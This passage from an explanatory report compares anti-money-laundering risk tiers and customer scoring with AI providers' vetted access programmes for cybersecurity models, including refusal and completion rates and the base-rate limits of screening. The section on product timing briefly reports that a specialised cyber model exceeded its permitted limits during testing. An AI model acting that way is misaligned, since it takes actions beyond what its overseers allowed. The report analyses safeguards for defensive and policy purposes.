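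The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. It scored lower when OpenAI asked the models to find flaws and write them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. So Red adds some skill, but the jump from 2% to 95% measures how much less often the model refuses.

OpenAI reported a similar result for GPT-6 Cyber in November. On a test called RemoteExploitBench, the model completed 95% of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Blue leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place, so the test in effect compares Red with what the public can use.

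International Business Times points out that outsiders have done little to confirm OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Cyber. Even if the completion rates are accurate, they measure only what happens after approval. A criminal who reached Red with a convincing application would presumably get the same 95% completion rate as a hospital's security team. Judging the checks themselves would require knowing how many dishonest applicants OpenAI approves and how many honest ones it turns away.

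### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with far fewer users. In April 2026 it was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release, and contrasts this with OpenAI's attempt to reach as many defenders as possible.

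Approving only a few customers and approving thousands both have drawbacks. A provider with 40 customers can get to know each of them and watch what they do, and has fewer chances to approve the wrong one. But a small water company is unlikely to be among those 40, even though attackers may well be interested in it. OpenAI said in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. However, a provider that approves thousands of applicants will let in several who mean harm, even if its error rate is small.

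Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted security users capabilities that its public models might block. The company later split one model into two versions, Fable 5 for general release and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic also uses identity checks for Claude. Google restricted the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model.

The two companies have graded access in two ways. A provider can limit a model to a chosen group, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Or it can sell the model widely and relax the safeguards only for people it has vetted, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or with Astra under Red. The second approach gives the public most of the benefit, but the provider has to rely on its safeguards to prevent misuse by millions of users it knows little about.

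Approval for security work doesn't carry over to other dangerous subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reach OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical capabilities, but Daybreak covers only cybersecurity, and OpenAI's other safeguards still apply to Daybreak users. The vaccine researcher in Wybitul's example would gain nothing from Daybreak and would need separate checks.

### The programmes beside the FATF tiers

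OpenAI's levels and FATF's look alike at first, since both ask for more evidence as the stakes rise:

| Level | Trigger | Evidence asked for | What it unlocks | Review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF simplified | An assessment has shown lower risk | Identity, sometimes verified later; purpose sometimes inferred | Often a limited account | Lighter monitoring, fewer updates | None in Recommendation 10 |
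| FATF standard | Neither lower nor higher risk found | Verified identity, beneficial owners, purpose | Ordinary services | Ongoing monitoring | None in Recommendation 10 |
| FATF enhanced | Higher risk, or a fixed rule such as the one on foreign officials | Standard evidence, plus source of wealth or more about purpose | The same ordinary services | Closer monitoring, often senior approval | None in Recommendation 10 |
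| OpenAI default | Signing up | Usually no identity document | General models with standard safeguards | Automated checks on use | Not applicable |
| OpenAI organisation verification | OpenAI requires it for a model, feature or programme | Business records, government identity document, or both | That model, feature or programme, if no other approval is needed | Checks on records and documents, with no manual override | Only where the notice or product offers one |
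| Daybreak Blue | A defender applies | For individuals, identity document and security key; for organisations, planned work and capabilities | Fewer refusals on some general models | OpenAI reviews the application and monitors use | None in OpenAI's overview |
| Daybreak Red | An organisation applies | Stronger verification | Specialised models and fewer refusals on the strongest general ones | Separate approval, and another for GPT-6 Cyber; monitoring | None in OpenAI's overview |

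The main difference, shown in the fourth column, is that FATF's tiers mostly vary how closely a bank examines the customer, while OpenAI's mostly vary the product. The tile importer partly owned by a foreign minister has to answer more questions than the one owned by two sisters, but if both pass, they get the same kind of account. At OpenAI, each further check unlocks a model that is more capable or refuses fewer requests, and customers who never apply still get the general models.

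"Higher risk" therefore means something different to a bank than to OpenAI. A bank applies enhanced due diligence because something about the customer or the business worries it, which is often what FATF's guidance on risk calls a threat. OpenAI applies its strictest checks to Red organisations because of the possible consequence, in FATF's terms, of a model that could do great damage in the wrong hands. Those organisations may be among its most trustworthy customers.

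This also changes what a dishonest customer has to do. A money launderer wants to look ordinary, because ordinary customers face fewer questions. Someone who wants to misuse AI can either apply for a higher tier and try to look like an exceptionally good defender, or stay in the lowest tier, where there are few identity checks, and try to get past the safeguards. Better customer checks do not help against the second approach.

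Both systems are somewhat more mixed than this. Banks also adjust the product for low-risk customers, since the cleaner's account has lighter checks partly because it has tight limits. Singapore's limited accounts for people with past convictions do the same for higher-risk customers. The nearest AI equivalent is OpenAI's stricter refusals for flagged users, because these users keep a working service but can do less harm with it. A bank with doubts about a customer would normally also ask more questions, and the answers might clear the customer.

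When a check fails, a bank has to turn the customer away, but under OpenAI's verification rules the applicant keeps the access they had before. This harms an honest applicant much less than losing a bank account would, which makes the lack of a guaranteed appeal easier to defend. The rule is more worrying when an applicant fails because they submitted a forged passport, since they also keep their access.

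The difference matters most to people who don't fit the categories. For example, an independent penetration tester with 20 years of experience and no company of her own can pass the identity check, register a security key and receive Blue. However, the August figures suggest that a Blue model will refuse nearly all of her advanced requests. Red is open only to organisations, apart from a few existing exceptions that nobody can apply for. A bank that found her unusual could ask for more evidence and then give her a full account, whereas she can't get into Red by adding evidence to OpenAI's individual application. She could register a company and apply through it, but an attacker could do the same.

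## How is a customer or a product scored for risk?

FATF doesn't prescribe a way to combine the facts that raise or lower a customer's risk. For example, a restaurant's risk is higher if it takes cash but lower if it deals only with local suppliers. A bank can settle such cases with a numerical score, which also makes two employees more likely to rate the same restaurant the same way.

Regulators let banks design most of the scoring system themselves, within limits. In the European Union, those limits come from guidelines that the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued in 2021 to replace a 2018 text. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, adopted them in September 2021.

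### From facts to a tier

The bank first chooses its factors. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *AML/CFT/CPF Guidance Notes* (2026) require four: the customer, the product, the country, and the channel through which the two sides deal with each other. The bank then writes rules for grading each factor, for instance from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest). It also gives each factor a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%. The score is the sum of the grades multiplied by their weights:

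*S* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *S* is the score, *g* is the grade for a factor and *w* is its weight. Finally, the bank sets cut-offs. Suppose that a score below 2 leads to simplified due diligence, a score of 3.5 or more leads to enhanced, and anything in between leads to standard. With equal weights, a family restaurant might score as follows:

| Factor | Facts | Grade | Weight | Contribution |
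|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Most diners pay in cash | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Product | Account accepts large cash deposits | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Country | Owners and suppliers are all local | 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Channel | Owner applied at the branch | 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| **Score** | | | | **2.75** |

The restaurant gets standard due diligence. In the Gibraltar regulator's own example, a riskier customer with grades of 4, 5, 5 and 3 scores 4.25 and counts as high risk.

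The weights need not be equal. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission suggests that a firm whose channel risk is low and much the same for every customer could cut the weight for channel risk to 10% and raise the others to 30%. This makes sense, because a factor with the same grade for everyone can't help the firm tell its customers apart. With these weights, the restaurant would score 3.10 and the riskier customer 4.10, so neither would change tier.

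Risk scores only rank customers, and the bank chooses the weights behind them. A customer who scores 4 is therefore not necessarily twice as likely to launder money as one who scores 2. Only evidence about outcomes can show whether the customers with the highest scores do more harm.

The cut-offs also determine how many customers the bank has to examine closely. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of twelve banks, recommends in its *Guidance on the Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that banks move attention and resources towards higher-risk customers and drop checks that achieve little. A bank with enough staff to examine 500 customers closely gains little from a cut-off that selects 5,000. But if it raises the cut-off only to match its staffing, some customers it considers dangerous will get ordinary checks.

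### What the weights may not do

The EBA guidelines let a bank give more weight to the factors it considers more important, and the weights can vary between products and types of customer. For example, a bank might decide that a customer's family ties to a high-risk country matter less because the product they want is hard to misuse. The guidelines set five conditions:

- no single factor should have undue influence on the weighting;
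- profit should not affect the rating;
- the weights must not make it impossible for any customer to count as high risk;
- they cannot overrule situations that the law always treats as high risk;
- the bank must be able to override an automatic score, and should record why it did so.

A bank can break the third condition without noticing. Suppose a small bank with only local customers grades them all 1 for country, weights its four risk factors equally, and sets its cut-off for enhanced due diligence at 4.25. The worst customer gets 5 on the other three factors and scores (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4, or 4.0. No customer can reach the top tier, even though the system still produces a plausible score for every applicant. The Gibraltar regulator advises firms to consider testing their scoring against a range of scenarios, and a firm could find this fault by testing one invented customer with the worst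 possible grades.

Banks often buy scoring software from another company. The EBA guidelines still require them to understand how it combines the risk factors, and to be able to show their supervisor that the scores reflect the banks' own view of the risk. Gibraltar's regulator wants a person to review and sign off on each assessment, and calls for human oversight where AI has automated part of the work.

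By contrast, nobody at OpenAI can override the result of its organisation verification. A bank following the EBA guidelines must be able to override its risk scores. OpenAI's rule is easier to defend for checking whether a passport is genuine than it would be for judging how much risk the passport's holder presents.

### How an average hides an extreme fact

With equal weights, a customer with the worst grade on one factor and the best on the other three scores (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.0, which only just qualifies for standard due diligence on the cut-offs above. If the bank used ten equally weighted factors, a customer with one worst grade and nine best grades would score 1.4 and could qualify for simplified due diligence. Adding factors makes an assessment look more thorough, but it also reduces the effect of each high-risk grade on the score.

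On a five-point scale, a single factor can add at most four times its weight to the score of a customer who rates 1 on everything else. To raise that customer from 1 to the 3.5 cut-off on its own, the factor would need a weight of 62.5%, leaving 37.5% for all the other factors combined.

One solution is an override, a rule that sets the tier directly when a particular fact applies. Gibraltar's regulator gives the example of a politically exposed person who scores 1 for product, country and channel. The firm ignores the average, records a score of 100 and treats the customer as high risk. The same applies to a customer established in a high-risk country, and firms can add their own overrides.

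Gibraltar also uses a weaker override that sets a minimum. If a customer has links to a country that Gibraltar's national risk assessment identifies as high risk, such as Spain or Morocco, the firm must not grade the country risk as low or use simplified due diligence. The customer can still be placed in the standard tier.

Another solution is a maximum rule like Toh and Jain's, under which the worst grade determines the tier. It can't miss an extreme grade, but it puts many customers in the top tier. If each of ten unrelated factors gives 5% of customers the worst grade, about 40% of customers will have at least one. The rule also fits badly with the EBA guidelines, which state that an isolated factor does not necessarily change a customer's category unless the law requires it. Overrides are more selective because the bank or the law has to name the facts that justify them.

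A bank can also leave the tier unchanged and respond directly to the extreme fact. If a remote customer may be an impostor, the Gibraltar regulator suggests additional steps to verify identity, whatever the overall score. This burdens the customer less than full enhanced due diligence, which might include questions about wealth that are irrelevant to impersonation.

### Risk before and after controls

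Inherent risk is the risk before the bank does anything to reduce it, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. *The Risk Factors Guidelines* (2018), from the European Supervisory Authorities, defined "risk" as inherent risk alone. In the current guidelines, which replaced that text, the EBA defines both and tells banks to consider both.

If the restaurant's owner had applied by phone, the bank might have graded the channel 4 instead of 1. The score would then be 3.5, enough for enhanced due diligence. If the bank also matched a live selfie to the owner's passport and required the first payment to come from an account in the restaurant's name at another bank, it could reasonably lower the channel grade to 2. The score would fall to 3.0, and the restaurant would return to the standard tier.

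Counting controls in this way can become circular. Suppose the bank lowers the product grade because its staff review the cash deposits every week. The restaurant drops to the standard tier, where nobody reviews deposits weekly, and the original risk returns. A limit on cash deposits avoids this problem if it applies in every tier.

Guidance differs on whether a customer's risk rating can reflect controls. The EBA lets banks take controls into account when they categorise customers. The Wolfsberg Group describes low, medium and high ratings as a way to divide up inherent risk, meaning risk before controls, and to guide how much due diligence each customer gets. The Wolfsberg method avoids the circularity of basing a rating on controls that depend on the rating, but a built-in limit doesn't lower the rating unless the bank treats the limit as part of the product.

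A bank must also do a firm-wide assessment of its own risk, covering all its products, customers, countries and channels. The EBA guidelines tell banks to use the results when deciding how much initial due diligence each type of customer needs. Scores for individual customers contribute to this assessment but can't replace it. If a bank has 1,000 restaurants that each score 2.75, none of them stands out, but together they expose the bank to a great deal of cash, so it may need staff who know what a restaurant's takings should look like.

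The EBA expects a bank to set a date each year for updating its firm-wide assessment, and warns that a generic, off-the-shelf assessment is unlikely to meet the legal requirements. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA (2026), which took over the EBA's work in this field at the end of 2025, consulted on minimum standards for these assessments. Mondaq's *AMLA’s BWRA Consultation* (2026) lists common failings in existing assessments, including controls that firms certify themselves without testing and poor records of how firms chose their weights.

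A firm that overrates its controls will underestimate its residual risk. AMLA's draft method for rating banks therefore doesn't rely on the banks' own risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft RTSs*. Supervisors would score inherent risk and the quality of controls separately, then combine the scores. In one case that AMLA's *Assessment and classification of the residual risk profile of credit institutions* (2025) covers, the residual score equals the inherent score, so the bank gets no credit for its controls. An AI company that scored its own safeguards would also be tempted to overrate them.

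### A score for an AI customer

Suppose the independent penetration tester who couldn't get into Daybreak Red registers a company and applies to another provider for a specialised cybersecurity model. That provider scores applicants on six factors. The weights, grades and cut-offs here are invented, and they don't describe any real provider's system:

| Factor | Facts | Grade | Invented weight | Contribution |
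|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified passport, but the company is a month old | 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Stated use | Attacking clients' systems with their permission | 4 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Sector | Security consultancy | 3 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Country | No particular concerns | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Route of access | Direct account, with requests visible to the provider | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Capability requested | Specialised cybersecurity model | 5 | 25% | 1.25 |
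| **Score** | | | | **3.35** |

The identity grade is medium because the Wolfsberg Group advises that newly established companies may be riskier than older ones. She gets standard checks under the same cut-offs the bank uses.

Suppose the provider moves five percentage points of weight from country to capability. The applicant's score rises to 3.55, which puts her in the enhanced tier, even though neither she nor the model she is asking for has changed.

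Moving weight between two factors changes the score by the amount moved multiplied by the difference between their grades. On a five-point scale, a shift of five percentage points can change a score by up to 0.2. Any customer within 0.2 of a cut-off might therefore change tier because of a small difference in weights, and the provider could hardly defend its weights as exact. The provider could rerun its scores with several sets of weights and have a person review the customers whose tier keeps changing.

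Her description of her work makes a bigger difference. If she had written "reviewing my own code", which might be graded 1, her score would have been 2.75. Her honest answer raised her score by 0.60 points, and a criminal would probably give the safer one. A provider can reduce this problem by giving a low grade only to a use it has confirmed, for example by looking at contracts with clients, so that harmless wording alone doesn't lower an applicant's score.

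Adding capability to the other factors also creates a problem. If she asked for an ordinary chatbot, with a capability grade of 1, she would score 2.35 and get the same standard checks as for the cybersecurity model. An applicant with a 1 for everything except capability would score exactly 2.0 for the specialised model. If the provider moved one percentage point of weight from capability to another factor, that applicant would qualify for simplified checks on the provider's most dangerous product.

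FATF treats risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which suggests why adding the customer and product scores doesn't work well. A dangerous person can do little with a harmless model, so each score should affect the weight of the other, as it would if the provider multiplied them. A simpler option is to rate the product separately and use its rating to set the minimum evidence that every applicant must provide. The customer's score can then add checks but never remove that minimum. OpenAI does roughly this by reserving the relaxed version of GPT-6 Astra for Red customers.

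### Product risk and capability thresholds

Banks assess a product by asking how useful it would be to a criminal. The EBA guidelines cover how far the product hides the people behind it, how complex it is, and how much money it can move. Account information services, which show customers their accounts at several banks in one place, carry so little inherent risk that the EBA considers simplified due diligence appropriate in most cases.

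Gibraltar's regulator gives the example of applying the highest product score to a customer who uses several products. An average would let a customer make a risky service look safer by also opening a savings account. An AI provider could apply the same rule to a customer who uses both an ordinary model and a specialised one.

FATF's Recommendation 15 requires financial institutions to assess the risks of a new product or business practice before they launch it, and to take appropriate measures to manage those risks. This also applies to new technology in an existing product. For instance, a bank that wants to add instant foreign transfers to its app has to consider how a launderer might use them. It might then launch with a low daily limit. Recommendation 15 doesn't set a scale or a pass mark, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on the people who write it.

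AI developers have a more specific test. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model's capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm included the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reached High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development.

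These levels measure what a model can do, not how many customers will want to misuse it or how likely they are to get past the safeguards. A Critical model would still be Critical if only five trusted engineers could use it. In banking terms, the level describes part of the inherent risk, mainly the possible consequence. An assessment under Recommendation 15 is broader because it considers who is likely to use the product and how the bank will control them.

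A model could therefore fall below High in every category and still be a risky product. If it wrote convincing messages for thousands of small frauds, the total harm might be serious without coming close to OpenAI's definition of severe. A bank couldn't ignore comparable risks in its own products, since money laundering usually relies on ordinary accounts and transfers. However, AI developers have firmer evidence of a model's capability than a bank usually has about a product nobody has used yet, because they can run the model through the same hacking tasks as its predecessor and compare the results.

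The timing also differs. Nobody can launder money through a new type of account until the bank offers it, so an assessment just before launch is early enough. But an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as GPT-5.6-Cyber might have done when it exceeded its permitted limits in OpenAI's tests. This is a good reason to require safeguards on Critical models during development.

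Recommendation 15 is more useful for changes made after a model's release. A developer might connect an existing model to a web browser, sell it through a new reseller, or remove a classifier for approved customers. The last two changes don't make the model more capable, but all three are the kind of new product, delivery channel or use of technology that a bank would have to assess before going ahead.

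## How well do risk scores find the customers who do harm?

The family restaurant scored 2.75, but the score can't show whether its owner launders money. A bank usually can't test its scores because it doesn't know which of its customers are criminals.

Card fraud comes to light when a cardholder notices a strange payment and complains. Money laundering has no direct victim to complain, so it can stay hidden for longer (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022, *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*). A launderer whom nobody suspects remains in the bank's records as an ordinary customer, so if the bank checks its risk scores against those records, it will count his low score as correct.

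*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) says that a bank rarely learns whether the customers it reports as suspicious are guilty. In the United States, the authorities won't confirm whether they are. McKinsey's *Flushing out the money launderers with better customer risk-rating models* therefore suggests that investigators label perhaps 1,000 files as high or low risk, so that the bank can fit its scoring model to their answers. A model built this way reproduces the investigators' judgments. If they all miss launderers who use art dealerships, the model will probably miss them too, and still get excellent results when tested against the investigators' labels.

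### Sensitivity, false positives and precision

Suppose for a moment that the bank did know who its launderers were. It could then describe its score with three measures:

- sensitivity, the share of harmful customers that the score flags;
- the false positive rate, the share of harmless customers that it flags;
- precision, the share of flagged customers who really are harmful.

A risk score can have high sensitivity and a low false positive rate but still have very low precision. Suppose one in 10,000 of a bank's one million customers is a launderer, and the score puts 90% of launderers and 5% of everyone else in the top risk tier. That tier would contain 90 of the 100 launderers and 49,995 of the 999,900 honest customers. Its precision would be 0.18%, or about one launderer in every 560 customers.

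The general formula is:

precision = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of all customers who are harmful.

Accuracy, the share of all customers whom the score classifies correctly, is much less useful. This bank's score classifies 95% of customers correctly, but a score that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% correctly and catch no launderers. For this reason, Jensen and Iosifidis strongly advise against using accuracy to judge anti-money laundering systems.

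Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With the same score and the same million customers, it changes as follows:

| Share of customers who are harmful | Harmful customers flagged | Harmless customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |

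In every row, a flag multiplies the odds that a customer is harmful by 18 (90% divided by 5%). Even so, a flagged customer is more likely to be harmful than harmless only if more than one customer in 19 is harmful. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, the bank would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.009% before a flagged customer was as likely to be harmful as harmless.

Whether 0.18% is good enough depends on what the bank does with the customers it flags. Spending an hour on each of the 50,085 flagged customers would occupy about 30 staff for a year and could find up to 90 launderers, which might be worthwhile. Closing all the accounts would be much harder to defend, since the bank would turn away more than 500 honest customers for each launderer.

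Enhanced due diligence can work as a second filter. Suppose questions about the source of wealth have the same error rates as the score, and their errors are independent of the score's. After both checks, 81 launderers and about 2,500 honest customers would remain flagged, and precision would rise to 3%. In practice the errors are probably related, because a launderer who has invented a convincing business to get a low score may have invented its accounts as well.

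An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. An overall rate of 5% could combine a rate of 15% for the tenth of customers who are recent migrants with one of under 4% for the rest. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a test called equalised odds, which requires true and false positive rates to be the same across protected groups.

### Tests on real bank data

The example may assume too high a detection rate. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites an earlier study of real, labelled data in which the model caught 52% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. At those rates, the bank would find 52 of its 100 launderers and still flag 49,995 honest customers.

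Most researchers can't get real data. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) mainly uses an artificial set of 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's confidential records. Other researchers can repeat a test on such data, but a good result shows that a method can find the patterns in the simulation, which may not include newer laundering techniques.

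Jullum and colleagues used a large set of real data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. DNB's rules raise alerts, staff dismiss most of them after a brief look, and experienced investigators examine the rest and decide what to report. The researchers trained a model on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016, using more than 1,000 variables such as the customer's age group, nationality, earlier alerts and recent payments. They tested it on 4,967 transactions from the next six months. DNB had reported 147 of these to the authorities and dismissed alerts on 2,410. The other 2,410 were ordinary transactions picked at random.

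The model would score a randomly chosen reported transaction from the test set higher than a randomly chosen unreported one about 91% of the time. This figure is called the AUC, and random guessing would give 50%. When the researchers used only transactions that had raised an alert, it fell to 82%, because transactions with dismissed alerts look more like reported ones than ordinary payments do.

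The model could also reduce the number of transactions staff have to review. To find 95% of the reported transactions, they would review 36% fewer than under the existing system. To find 80%, they would review 51% fewer, even after the researchers scaled down the existing workload to match the lower target.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of such technology, misleadingly describes the model as having detected 80% of suspicious cases. The researchers chose 80% as a target and calculated how much work it would take to reach it. The target was also 80% of the cases DNB had already reported, so the test can't show whether the model would find launderers whom DNB's rules and staff had missed. Some of the "ordinary" transactions might have been laundering that nobody had investigated.

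When the researchers left dismissed alerts out of the training data, the model's AUC fell from 91% to 85%. It had learned to tell reported transactions from ordinary ones, but not from those that merely looked odd. An AI provider that might later automate its vetting should therefore keep records of the applicants it investigated and cleared, as well as those it rejected.

Methods that look for unusual customers don't need labels, but launderers often try to look normal. These methods are also hard to evaluate, because an unusual customer may not be a launderer. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study that flagged 20 Brazilian export firms out of 819,990 as high risk, based on how far each firm's figures departed from the usual patterns.

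A study of an Italian factoring company, which buys businesses' unpaid invoices, came closer to measuring crime. It labelled 288 clients by whether they were connected to a money laundering trial. Jensen and Iosifidis call its results impressive, but the sample was small, and a connection to a trial doesn't prove a client's guilt.

### Do banks agree about who is risky?

McKinsey calls customer risk scores "notoriously inaccurate", with some high-risk customers rated too low and thousands of low-risk ones rated too high. It partly blames outdated information, because banks ask about details like occupation and salary when a customer opens an account and seldom update the answers. McKinsey advises banks on improving their scores, so it has some incentive to describe the current ones as inaccurate.

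If scores captured risk well, different banks would treat the same customer in roughly the same way, and they would treat riskier customers more cautiously. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested whether banks are more cautious with riskier customers by forming shell companies and asking banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. The researchers sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, according to PoliSciData's summary of the study. They randomly varied the company's risk and how much business it promised, then recorded whether the bank offered an account and whether it followed the rules on identification.

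In the published version of the research, the banks were moderately responsive to risk. In an earlier account, Nielson (2021) called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk" and blamed organisational scripts, the standard routines that staff follow with every customer. Smaller, less regulated intermediary firms seemed to pay more attention to differences between customers.

Even the milder result is a problem for the risk-based approach, since experienced banks should react strongly to a company that shows signs of terrorist financing. But the experiment measured the response to an email, and a bank that offers an account may still find the problem during due diligence. The researchers also signalled risk mainly through the company's links to particular countries, only one of the factors a bank would score.

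### Are 95% of alerts false?

People who write about money laundering often claim that about 95% of alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software company's blog, gives 90 to 95% and credits the accounting firm PwC. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* gives 95% and cites Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. Jensen and Iosifidis write that the figure can exceed 98%, citing a McKinsey article. The counts behind these figures are hard to find.

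The Brussels think tank CEPS (2021) puts false positives at 95 to 98% but adds that institutions pass them on to the authorities anyway. Such a report is much more serious for the customer than an alert that a bank clerk dismisses in five minutes, because it puts the customer's name in a police database.

Several studies do give actual counts or rates:

| Source of the alerts | What the system flagged | What staff judged suspicious | Share |
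|---|---|---|---|
| A financial institution in the United States | 6,113 alarms | 34 reported | 0.6% |
| DNB, 2014–2016 | 16,942 sampled alerts | 750 reported | 4.4% |
| An unnamed bank | 400,000 accounts | About 12,000 accounts | 3% |
| A live search for money mules, 2026 | Alerts from five sets of rules | Number not given | 61% |

The first three rows fit the popular claim quite well. The DNB figure is the least reliable of the three as an estimate of the bank's actual rate, because Jullum and colleagues filtered the alerts, for instance by keeping only one per case.

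The last row comes from *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a search for money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. The rules already had a 61% success rate, and a machine-learning system raised it to more than 89%. These results cover only one month and three analysts, but they show that the 95% figure is not inevitable. A system that looks for one well-understood kind of customer can do far better than one that tries to detect every kind of laundering.

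The analysts also found that some alerts came before any bad behavior. They could watch a flagged account for a few weeks, and bad behavior often began on it in that time. A bank would underestimate such a system if it counted every alert it couldn't confirm on the first day as false.

### How many reports lead to an investigation?

National financial intelligence units in the EU received almost a million suspicious transaction reports in 2014. Investigators followed up about 10% of them, a share that had hardly changed since 2006, according to a 2017 Europol study summarised by Professional Security. The 10% is a share of reported transactions, and nobody knows how many others went unreported, so BusinessLIVE's headline, *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017), overstates the finding.

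The figure also doesn't measure precision, because police may leave a good report alone when they are short of staff, and may investigate a poor one and find nothing. Rob Wainwright, then Europol's director, called the steady 10% surprising, and the agency urged banks to provide better data with their reports.

Countries also differ in what they count as a report. The UK and the Netherlands together received more than 65% of the reports, but the Dutch system collects reports of unusual transactions, and only those found to be suspicious may go to law enforcement. We should expect a low rate of investigation from a system designed to collect reports broadly and sort them later.

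### Does the system reduce crime?

Critics of the FATF system tend to look at how much criminal money the authorities recover, because even a perfect risk score would do little good if nobody acted on it. Europol's 2017 study put confiscations at barely 1% of criminal proceeds in the EU. Later figures are slightly better. ICIJ's *Money laundering criminals are adapting to new technology* reports that seizures in the EU rose from about €2.4 billion a year in the early 2010s to €4.1 billion in 2020 and 2021, but that authorities still confiscate less than 2% of criminal organisations' annual earnings. FATF (2025) itself refers to low levels of recovery worldwide.

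These percentages are rough. Researchers for the United Nations put money laundering at between 2.1% and 4% of the world economy, and the share recovered would be almost twice as high if the lower figure is right. But the share is small under any plausible estimate of criminal earnings.

FATF's assessors rate each country on 11 outcomes, such as how well it investigates money laundering and confiscates the proceeds. *Quantifying financial crime risk via a benchmark index* (2024) reports that most ratings for the more than 100 countries assessed by early 2021 were "moderate" or "low", the bottom two of four grades. Only a handful of countries were highly effective in any area.

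The poorest countries do worst in FATF's assessments. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries were rated "low". At the same meeting, FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, so that they can start with the most important reforms, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

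These ratings can be low for a country with few trained investigators, whether it has a lot of laundering or very little. Central Bank of The Bahamas (2020) warns that they are unreliable measures of how much laundering takes place, and contrasts them with agencies' ratings of government debt. An agency can eventually check a debt rating, because the government either repays its lenders or defaults.

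The critics also point to the cost. In 2020 Ronald Pol asked in the title of an article whether anti-money laundering was "the world's least effective policy experiment". Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. EU authorities seized about $4.4 billion a year. The figures cover different areas and slightly different years, but EU institutions spend more on compliance than EU authorities seize unless the EU accounts for less than 2% of worldwide compliance spending.

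Defenders of the system reply that recovery is the wrong test. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) argues that FATF's Recommendations have helped make it harder for drug traffickers, terrorists and corrupt rulers to abuse the financial system. Suppose that bank checks force a drug gang to pay a professional launderer 20% of its takings. That would cost the gang ten times as much as a 2% confiscation rate, but the recovery figures would not include it. Those figures also leave out crimes that people decide not to commit, so they would be zero if the system deterred every launderer.

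Deterrence is a good objection to using recovery as the only measure, but RUSI doesn't estimate the deterrent effect, so a lack of data weakens this argument as well as the critics' case. The obvious test is to compare similar countries with and without the rules, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to FATF's standards, which leaves few for comparison. The low recovery rate is also weak evidence against risk scores specifically, because police who don't follow up 90% of reports would recover little even if the reports were very good.

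### Errors in AI access checks

The same measures apply to AI, but a single result can count as either kind of error depending on who sent the request. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol with its ordinary safeguards completed 1.5% of advanced security requests. The safeguards would have missed 1.5% of the misuse if attackers had sent all the requests, but if legitimate defenders had sent them, the model would have failed to help in 98.5% of cases, mostly because it refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, so it would have helped with 95% of the attackers' requests or wrongly refused at most 5% of the defenders' requests. The specialised model is an improvement only if OpenAI can tell the two groups apart before it grants access.

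OpenAI's count of approved organisations doesn't show how well it identifies harmful applicants, since the count leaves out those it turned away. Undetected misuse is harder to count than wrongful rejections, because an attacker who gains access and behaves carefully looks like any other customer, as an undetected launderer does at a bank.

Checks on individual requests have the same base-rate problem as checks on bank customers. Wybitul estimated that even a clumsy system would demand verification for only 0.85% of queries, or 8,500 in a million. If one query in 10,000 is harmful and the system catches every one, 8,400 of those 8,500 demands, or almost 99%, will still go to harmless users. That may be acceptable when the demand is an identity check that an honest user can easily pass, but much less so if the provider bans everyone it flags.

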